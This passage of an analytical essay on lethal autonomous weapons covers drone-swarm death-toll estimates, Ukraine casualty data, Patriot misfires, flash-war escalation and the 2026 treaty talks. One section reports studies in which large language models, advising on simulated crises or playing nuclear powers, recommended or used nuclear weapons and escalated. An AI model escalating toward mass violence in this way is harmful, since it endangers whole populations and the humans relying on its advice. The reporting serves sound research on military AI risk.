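10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 1,750

That is 0.175 deaths per weapon. The 0.7 is the low end of the figures Ukrainian operators gave CSIS for terminal guidance, mostly against targets a pilot had already found, so it is probably too high for a weapon pursuing a person on its own. The other numbers are invented to illustrate what each claim assumes, and are not a basis for predicting an attack.

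| Claim | Weapons launched | Deaths if every weapon kills one person | Deaths at 0.175 per weapon | Main factor left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots*: $25 million, at an assumed $100 per drone | 250,000 | 250,000 | about 44,000 | Surviving defences |
| Light-show drones with bombs (Modern War Institute) | 2,018 | 2,018 | about 350 | Finding a person |
| A shipping container (Russell) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 175,000 | Finding a person within range |
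| A hangar (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion | about 1.5 billion | Building and launching the weapons |

These discounts are large, but a container of weapons that killed a sixth as many people as Russell imagines would still kill nearly as many as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The film's price of $25 million to kill half a city looks far too low. If half a city means 500,000 people, then at 0.175 deaths per drone the attacker would need about 2.9 million drones, which leaves less than $9 for each.

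The light-show row comes from Kallenborn's shorter article, which cites Intel's flight of 2,018 drones in 2018 as a sign of how easily swarms scale. The flight showed that one company can launch 2,000 aircraft together without collisions, which is a real part of the problem, but the drones followed pre-written paths and didn't have to search for anything.

Range may be the most neglected limit. A critic commenting on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that small drones cannot fly far, so a release from one or a few containers would endanger only a limited area. A rough calculation supports this. A drone with a range of 2 kilometres can reach about 12.6 square kilometres around its container. In a dense city, with 10,000 people per square kilometre, about 126,000 people live in that area, or one for every eight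 drones if the container held a million. Even if the drones killed all of them, the toll would be below the 175,000 in the table. To use a million such weapons fully, the attacker would have to spread them over many sites, and each site would require more people and vehicles and increase the chance of discovery.

The factors also change with the number of drones launched. If the defenders can shoot down at most 5,000 drones, an attack with 5,000 kills no one, one with 10,000 kills 1,750 people, and one with 20,000 kills 5,250. Doubling the attack from 10,000 to 20,000 drones triples the deaths, which is why Kallenborn thinks armies will be under pressure to build ever larger swarms.

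People become harder to find once an attack begins, because the first explosions send other people indoors. Drones that don't coordinate will also pick some of the same targets. If 10,000 drones each chose at random among 10,000 exposed people, about 3,700 people would not be targeted. A coordinated swarm could divide up the targets, but it would depend on communication links that a defender can attack.

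Identical drones with identical software also tend to fail together, because the same fog or the same trick can fool all their cameras. Russell remarks that a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough for an army, which can always send three. If failures were independent, at least one of the three would work 99.2 percent of the time, but the chance is lower when failures are shared. An attack with an expected toll of 1,750 might therefore kill either several thousand people or almost nobody.

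The number of deaths per hit can be well above one if the weapon carries a larger warhead or strikes a crowd, or below one, since many people survive small explosions. If drones carried a contagious pathogen, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest they might, the death toll would no longer depend much on the number of drones. That would be a biological weapon, and drones are one of several ways to release a pathogen.

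Autonomous weapons still need people to charge, arm, load and transport them. At one minute each, preparing 10,000 weapons takes 167 hours, and preparing a million takes about eight working years. A group of twenty could prepare a million in five months, or a factory could deliver them ready to fly, and most of its workers need not know what the weapons are for. The number of people needed therefore still grows with the number of weapons, but very slowly. This claim is weaker than the usual one, but most of the concern remains.

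### Scharre's objections and the war in Ukraine

*Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the best-known criticism of *Slaughterbots*, appeared a month after the film. Paul Scharre, who wrote it, worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He thought the film was effective propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban.

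Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that Scharre found in the film, which he thought ranged from questionable to fanciful:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

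He was scathing about the film's treatment of defences. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and net small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But he accepted that the technology existed, and that nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, any more than anyone could stop them driving cars into crowds. His disagreement with Russell was about scale, since he expected attacks with a few crude drones rather than thousands of good ones.

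Russell and three co-authors replied in January 2018. Their central claim, quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), was that autonomy inescapably allows a small number of people to launch essentially unlimited numbers of such weapons. They also pointed out that the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan, was already in mass production, and they doubted that the promised defences would work.

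The central claim follows for launching the weapons, but not for whether they arrive, find anyone or kill them. Scharre's point about defences concerned those later steps. The Switchblade was also an imperfect example, because an operator watches its video and chooses the target.

The war in Ukraine has shown that Russell was closer to the truth about mass production. Ukraine buys millions of drones, many of them small, cheap and lethal, from an industry that grew up in a few years. But Scharre's first assumption was about production for use as weapons of mass destruction, and neither Ukraine nor Russia has used small drones in that way. Crews send most of them out one at a time, against a particular vehicle or soldier. Nor is any government known to be mass-producing the palm-sized, face-recognising weapon of the film, nine years after its release. In the Future of Life Institute podcast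 *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell said that a well-funded crash programme could deploy mass swarms in under two years. Either nobody has tried, or the work is secret, or it is harder than he thought.

The war in Ukraine shows that some defences against drones work. Jammers bring down many of them, and both armies have hung nets over roads near the front. But this offers little reassurance about a surprise attack on a city, because the nets protect only a few routes that soldiers know to be in danger, and they went up after the attacks had started. Jamming looked like the most promising defence in 2017, but terminal guidance has since weakened it.

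Delivering drones to distant targets has proved easier than a sceptic might have guessed, at least for a state. In the June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, Ukraine moved its drones deep into Russia by truck, much as in Tegmark's scenario. But President Zelenskyy said that the operation took more than a year and a half to prepare and used 117 drones with a corresponding number of operators. By his account, although the attack looked scalable, it still needed one person for each drone.

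The war has not settled whether Scharre's two assumptions about terrorists are right, because both sides are states with large industries behind them. It has made parts, designs and skilled people more common, but nobody has yet shown that a small group could assemble thousands of drones unnoticed.

### Recorded deaths from drones

UN counts give some idea of how many civilians drones already kill and injure. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded 2,514 civilian deaths in 2025. Short-range drones caused 577 of them, nearly a quarter, and injured another 3,288 civilians. In 2024, they killed 226 and injured 1,528. In Sudan, the UN human rights office reported that drone strikes killed more than 500 civilians between 1 January and 15 March 2026. That is over four times the daily rate in Ukraine in 2025, although the Sudanese count includes large drones and the Ukrainian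 one does not.

Most of these drones had human operators, and others flew to coordinates that a person had entered. Having a human operator does not guarantee restraint. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian operators had deliberately pursued civilians in the Kherson region, watching them through the drones' cameras. The counts are therefore very weak evidence of how well autonomous weapons would distinguish civilians from military targets.

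Of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones in Ukraine in 2025, about 15 percent died. One strike can injure several people, so this is not the same as deaths per hit, but it suggests that one death per hit is a high figure for weapons of this kind.

Civilian counts greatly understate how many people drones kill, because most of the dead are soldiers. Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, estimated in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of all casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine. If that is roughly right, remotely operated drones have probably killed tens of thousands of people. Killing that many took years and a very large number of trained crews. A high death toll alone is therefore not evidence of scalability, which would mean that a few people could kill many quickly.

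Deaths from weapons that chose their own targets are a tiny fraction of this. The published deaths in Ukraine are those of several soldiers in the disputed "Terminator" test and three people in July 2026. Russell also cites a 2021 UN report on Libya, which said that forces had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones to hunt retreating fighters in 2020. The report gave no death toll and left it unclear whether the drones were choosing their own targets. There are too few cases to estimate a trend, let alone project one to a million deaths.

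### Nuclear weapons and Rwanda

Kallenborn puts the death toll of the Hiroshima atomic bomb at about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians. At 0.175 deaths per weapon, an attacker would need between 510,000 and 830,000 drones to kill as many people. This is fairly close to his guess on the podcast that a million drones might match the bombs of 1945. He did not think drones could match the largest nuclear weapons.

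Half a million drones must each find and hit a person, in weather that may ground them and against defences that range from nets to ordinary guns, whereas only one nuclear weapon has to get through and it doesn't need to locate individual people. Kallenborn concludes that swarms would make a poor deterrent for this reason, since a threat deters only if the other side believes it will work. He does expect them to be highly effective against people in the open with no defences.

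Russell replies that focusing on matching the explosion misses what is new about drones. A war fought with them could grow gradually from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, without crossing an obvious line like the first use of a nuclear weapon. An attacker could also take a city intact. Russell suggested on the podcast that a swarm might control an area the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and then staying. His point about gradual escalation seems right and important. The occupation is less plausible because small drones run out of power quickly. Kallenborn notes that a swarm can operate only as long as its shortest-lasting drone, and that recharging stations would become targets.

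The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is the better comparison for the scalability argument because it shows how many people a mass killing takes when they must kill each victim themselves. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, and often used machetes. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. That is between two and five deaths per perpetrator. In the illustration above, twenty people prepare a container of a million weapons. If those weapons killed even 50,000 people, that would be 2,500 deaths per perpetrator.

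The organisers of the Rwandan genocide had to recruit 200,000 people through local officials, militias and the radio. At every step somebody could have refused, and some did. Autonomous weapons would make most of those refusals irrelevant. But the organisers found these people within weeks, in a country of about seven million, which suggests that a determined government can find enough willing killers more easily than the scalability argument implies.

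The killers could also find their victims, which drones might not be able to do. They knew their neighbours, and they set up roadblocks where they stopped people from escaping and read identity cards that recorded each person's ethnic group. A drone can't search a house or ask for papers. At the rates used here, killing as many people would take 2.9 to 4.6 million drones, and the attackers would still need a way to recognise their targets, such as a database of faces.

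Autonomous weapons would therefore make the least difference to a government that already has an army and many followers, and the most to one that fears its soldiers would refuse to kill. A small group with neither an army nor many followers would no longer need people to do the killing, but it would still have to acquire hundreds of thousands of weapons.

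## Who might use autonomous weapons, and how they could go wrong

Armies at war have the most obvious use for autonomous weapons. Governments that distrust their own soldiers might also want these weapons, and so might armed groups that have money but no air force. Any of these users could kill people they never meant to attack.

### States at war

Besides military reasons such as jamming and a shortage of soldiers, a government may have a political reason to want these weapons. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that machines make it politically easier to start a war, because fewer of the attacker's own people die. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers would, so the danger they describe would remain even if the weapons worked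 well.

A government that uses autonomous weapons against a weak opponent would probably face less protest at home. The opponent, unable to kill many of the attacker's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Small clashes between equally strong opponents would probably become more common, and any of them could grow into a larger war.

This is plausible, but much of it doesn't depend on autonomy. Remotely operated drones also keep their crews out of danger, and the United States used them for hundreds of strikes in Pakistan from 2004 onwards. The war in Ukraine also suggests that machines spare soldiers mainly when only one side has them. Both armies there have huge numbers of drones, and drones seem to cause most of the casualties.

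States are by far the best equipped to build and use autonomous weapons, with resources including factories, explosives, training data and people who can repair what breaks. Their main obstacle is a similarly equipped enemy that jams, deceives and shoots down the weapons and copies the ones that work.

Software can also speed up a war before any weapon is launched, by suggesting whom to attack. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. According to Grey and Segerie, the system scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which a person became a target. Lowering that threshold adds people to the target list on weaker evidence.

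Most of the public detail comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in 2024. They told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, that a sample check had found it right about 90% of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

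If the officers' figures are right and the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about five 40-hour weeks.

Even on this account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. It produced names from surveillance data, but officers approved the names and aircrews dropped the bombs.

A 20-second check is very weak approval, though. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human in the loop" is coming to mean a person who presses a button with little idea of why the system chose the target. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper about the US military's push to adopt AI at "wartime speed", argues that the spread of AI into more military tasks is now a more urgent problem than autonomy. Lavender supports that view, because an army with such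 a system can automate most of the work of choosing targets and still truthfully deny having an autonomous weapon.

### Governments acting against their own people

A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese leadership replaced him, and other units killed demonstrators.

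With autonomous weapons, a government would need far fewer people to carry out a crackdown, so fewer could refuse. Suppose a crackdown takes 10,000 soldiers and one in ten refuses. A thousand soldiers disobeying in public would be a crisis for any regime. If the same crackdown takes 100 technicians, the government can pick the 100 it trusts most, and they would never have to see the people they help to kill.

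Such a government would also avoid several of the limits on how many people these weapons could kill. Protesters rarely have jammers or air defences. The state may already hold a photograph of every adult, which would make it easier for the weapons to recognise particular people. Its drones would need to fly only a few streets from a police station.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would be bad at distinguishing peaceful protesters from violent ones and at judging how much force to use. These flaws should deter a police force that wants to stay within the law much more than a frightened dictator. Human Rights Watch also warns that the mere threat of such weapons could keep people from protesting. A dictator may want that effect, and weapons that sometimes kill bystanders are more frightening than ones that never do.

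The main obstacle is that a government can't stay in power just by dispersing protesters. It still needs people to make arrests, run ministries and keep the electricity on, and drones have no useful target in a general strike. There is no public record of a government using autonomous weapons against its own population, so this case rests on what weapons could do in principle and on how much past rulers depended on obedience.

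### Armed groups and cartels

Armed groups have used drones for about a decade. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from hobby drones on Iraqi troops in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In August 2025, a drone attack on a police helicopter killed at least 12 officers, according to the Colombian authorities.

Mexican cartels took up drones quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. If attacks continued at that rate, the 2023 total was more than double that of 2022. In 2025 Ukrainian investigators were looking into reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, although attacks in Mexico had begun to multiply well before those reports.

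The cartels want to kill rivals, frighten villagers off their land and keep the police away, without risking their own members. They can do this with off-the-shelf drones, home-made explosives and plenty of cash. They have less reason than an army to want autonomy, because they can hire pilots cheaply and usually want to hit someone in particular. That could change if the police buy jammers, just as jamming pushed Ukraine towards terminal guidance.

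Kempkey and colleagues write that human skill has so far spread from war zones to such groups, but knowledge of AI has not. They break the expected harm from terrorism into the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success. They judge that experience from war zones is likely to raise the share that succeed but unlikely to raise the number of attempts, and they consider an increase in severity only a realistic possibility. An armed group might copy a target-recognition program in an afternoon, but its main obstacle would still be getting explosives, workshops and places to launch from.

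### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unintended harm can happen even with a person in charge. The Patriot, an American air defence system, tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them and can fire automatically. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, drew lessons for autonomous weapons from the system's record.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system in Kuwait misclassified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the Patriot's own. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both men aboard the jet.

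A British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for such missiles were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, so a descending jet could match them. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else what was in the sky.

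On 2 April another Patriot system falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's later book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that the system was set to fire automatically. It fired interceptors that killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18.

A human approved the attack on the Tornado, but this added little protection because nearly everything the crew knew about the object came from the system whose output they were supposed to check. They had also trained mostly to recognise threats rather than false alarms.

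Friendly aircraft were also far more common than enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground and Iraq fired around 20 missiles. If every sortie had passed a Patriot and the software had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms. A crew could have gone through the whole war without seeing one, so a crew that did get a false alarm would have had good reason to believe it.

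Designers can share the blame for accidents with crews. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article about software in military accidents, quotes the US Navy's review of the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died. The reviewers found that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on sailors who learned on older equipment.

### One fault in every copy

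Weapons with identical software tend to fail together, whereas when one soldier misreads a situation, the soldier next to him may read it correctly. A shared fault can ruin an attack, but it can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examined the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets, and shared faults are one of the main ways an accident could become that large.

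Suppose an army sends out 10,000 weapons, each with a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. If their errors are independent, about 100 weapons will attack the wrong target, and almost always between 70 and 130. If instead one shared fault causes all the errors, there is a 99 percent chance that no weapon attacks the wrong target and a 1 percent chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 100 errors in both cases, so a safety target based on the average would not distinguish between them.

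Testing may also miss a fault that all copies of a weapon share. Testing a thousand copies in the same field and weather reveals little more than testing one copy a thousand times. If the fault appears only in snow, a summer test would miss it.

In an earlier version of the Patriot, for example, the clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer stored one tenth as a slightly rounded binary number. The rounding lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds, long enough for an incoming Scud missile to travel more than half a kilometre.

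On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours without a restart. It looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky and did not fire, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Every Patriot with that software had the same fault, but the error was smaller in batteries that had restarted more recently. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

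In that case the shared fault stopped a weapon from firing. In an autonomous weapon, a shared fault could also make thousands of copies fire at the wrong people. An army could reduce the danger by using several programs from different developers. That would cost more, and programs trained on the same footage might still make the same mistakes.

### Escalation faster than people can react

Automated systems can also cause harm by interacting, even when each works as its makers intended. The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the temporary loss at almost $1 trillion.

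WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that regulators traced the May 6 flash crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, the trader's algorithm sold 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If reselling then doubled the volume, it would sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had appeared.

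The regulators found that in one 14-second period the high-frequency programs traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. American prosecutors later charged a British trader with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders, so people still argue about what triggered it, though they argue less about the feedback between the programs.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. In its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010), CME Group, which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the original algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

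A military version might start with a patrol drone that moves closer to a foreign radar to identify it. The other side's software classifies the approach as preparation for an attack and jams the drone. The drone's side has programmed its systems to treat jamming as the start of an attack, so they fire at the jammer, and the other side's launchers fire back. All this could happen before an officer could pick up a telephone. Scharre called this a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018).

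A flash war would in some ways be worse than the comparison with a flash crash suggests. One company ran the exchange and could stop trading for everybody, but no one can pause both sides of a battle. After the pause, low prices gave traders a reason to buy, whereas deaths give people a reason to retaliate. Markets also recovered, while *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, points out that nothing could fully repair the destruction from even one nuclear weapon.

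In other respects, a fight between automated weapons would be slower than automated trading. A trade takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, but missiles and drones have to fly to their targets, and launchers run out of them. If the first exchange of fire destroys only machines, both governments can choose to call it an accident. There is no public record of two automated weapon systems escalating a fight by themselves, so the danger is a reasonable inference.

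Human delay has helped before. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *Out of the Loop Again* raises the possibility that the next person in his position will just trust the machine, much as the Patriot crew did.

### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models could influence a war at a higher level of command than a drone's targeting software, by advising the people who decide how to respond to an attack. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but those humans may still ask a model for options.

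Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a state should escalate in a crisis. In those 76, the model had to recommend one of three options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

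In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but actual use in under 2 percent. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not see this variation. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, although the researchers caution that some of these differences may reflect real national policies.

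Longer games have produced far more nuclear use. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time what to announce and what to do, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. Over 21 games and 329 turns, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender.

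GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently when it is about to lose.

Repetition explains part of the gap between under 2 percent and 64 to 86 percent. A 2 percent chance of nuclear use per turn adds up to about 28 percent over 16 turns, roughly the average length of a game. The rest probably comes from the set-up, because every game was a nuclear crisis that ended with a winner and a loser. The percentages are rough, since each rests on 14 plays. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

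Neither experiment had human players, so neither can show that models escalate more than people do. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students in four training exercises. In the three exercises with a second round, both the students and the models chose more severe actions in that round. The students' escalation was somewhere in the middle of the models' range. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second.

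Grey and Segerie write that military AI systems consistently recommend more aggressive actions than human strategists. That claim now looks too strong, although Payne cites an earlier US–China exercise in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Students are also a weaker comparison than experienced officials.

The claim is based in large part on a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models in the experiment ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days and picked from 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a war. All five models tested escalated, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results for 12 newer ones. But *Managing Escalation* also reports that escalation fell substantially when the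 2024 game was repeated with two simple changes to how people used the models. At least some of the aggression therefore seems to come from how people set the models up, which an army can change more easily than the models themselves.

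## Laws and defences against autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war still apply to anyone who uses one, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether these laws are enough, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue the discussions for two more years.

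### How one state can block a text

Most of the debate over autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention itself contains few rules, and its five protocols regulate particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and is bound only by those it accepts.

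Member states decide by consensus, so in practice a text passes only if none of the 128 objects. A single state can therefore block a protocol that it would have been free not to join. The majority cannot outvote an objector and can only offer concessions, and a state that would be happy with no agreement has little reason to accept the first offer. In the Finnish briefing paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Creutz (2026) saw some momentum towards regulation but warned that individual great powers could block it in this way.

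Member states can agree on a ban by consensus, as they did in 1995 for blinding laser weapons, before any army had put them into wide use, though few armies wanted them much. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had to write separate treaties, in 1997 and 2008, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The convention has banned no weapon since the 1990s, but it did add a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (roughly "The killer robots are already here"), a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, wrongly claims that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

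### The talks of 2026

In 2023 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the group could draft the contents of an agreement without settling whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 states declared in September 2025 that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later 76 states wanted negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Seventy of them were members of the convention, which is a majority of the members but far from consensus.

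The group adopted its final report early on 5 September, after the session ran past its scheduled end the day before. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a Washington Post investigation. They removed the requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, a provision on ethics, and a rule that people must review targets identified by AI before an attack. References to design and development were also removed. The final text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

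The cuts also weakened the provisions that remained. The draft still prohibited the use of weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit. In its paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) had read this prohibition together with a paragraph that required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Without that paragraph, an army can more easily claim that it anticipated a weapon's effects, because it doesn't have to show how.

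On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, in Mexico's Excélsior, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. The committee decides by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but the resolution doesn't oblige any state to negotiate.

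Fifty states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting from The Guardian. The United States instead proposed spending five years on a non-binding text.

The Review Conference, which the convention's members hold every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. Before the conference, Excélsior reported that Russia wanted to prevent the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Several formal meetings were cancelled because of the dispute, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer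 Robots'* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold works for Lex International and plainly wants a treaty, but he gives the successive wordings, which other people in the room could contradict if he were wrong. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

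Under the final mandate, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Any member can block that step too. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. The experts could write the same rules under either verb, but states that agree to negotiate a protocol have accepted that the result should be law, and the change of verb let Russia avoid accepting that.

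### The case for a treaty and the case against

The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with the existing laws of war. Russia has also long argued that existing law is enough. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said that the Americans looked for a compromise while the Russians deliberately obstructed. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

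Both governments also have a practical interest in remaining free to use such weapons. Russia has probably already used them in Ukraine. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, less than four weeks after the expert group finished, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

The argument that existing law is enough has some force, because a commander who sends any weapon to attack a crowded market is already committing a war crime. States that want a treaty reply that the laws of war place duties on states and people, not on machines, and that this can leave nobody accountable. ThePrint quotes the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, describing this argument. If a weapon mistakes a tractor for a gun and kills a farmer, a court might struggle to convict either the commander, who didn't intend it, or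 the programmer, who never knew about the tractor. A rule that set out what the commander had to check before launch would let the court judge whether the commander had done so.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has campaigned for binding rules since 2013 and is particularly worried that cheap weapons will multiply quickly. It counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty at the conference. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, which suggests that an army can depend heavily on drones and still see some value in limits.

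Support may be weaker than the totals suggest. Antena 3 lists France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, yet both had signed Ireland's call for negotiations. Both reports rely on The Guardian, and either one of them is wrong or the two governments wanted to negotiate without promising a binding result. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which an analyst quoted by Excélsior calls calculated ambiguity. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at the close of the expert group that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

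Treaty supporters could now go to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join the resulting treaty. They also stayed out of the 1997 mine ban, which most countries eventually joined. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the mine ban in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared an invasion.

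### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

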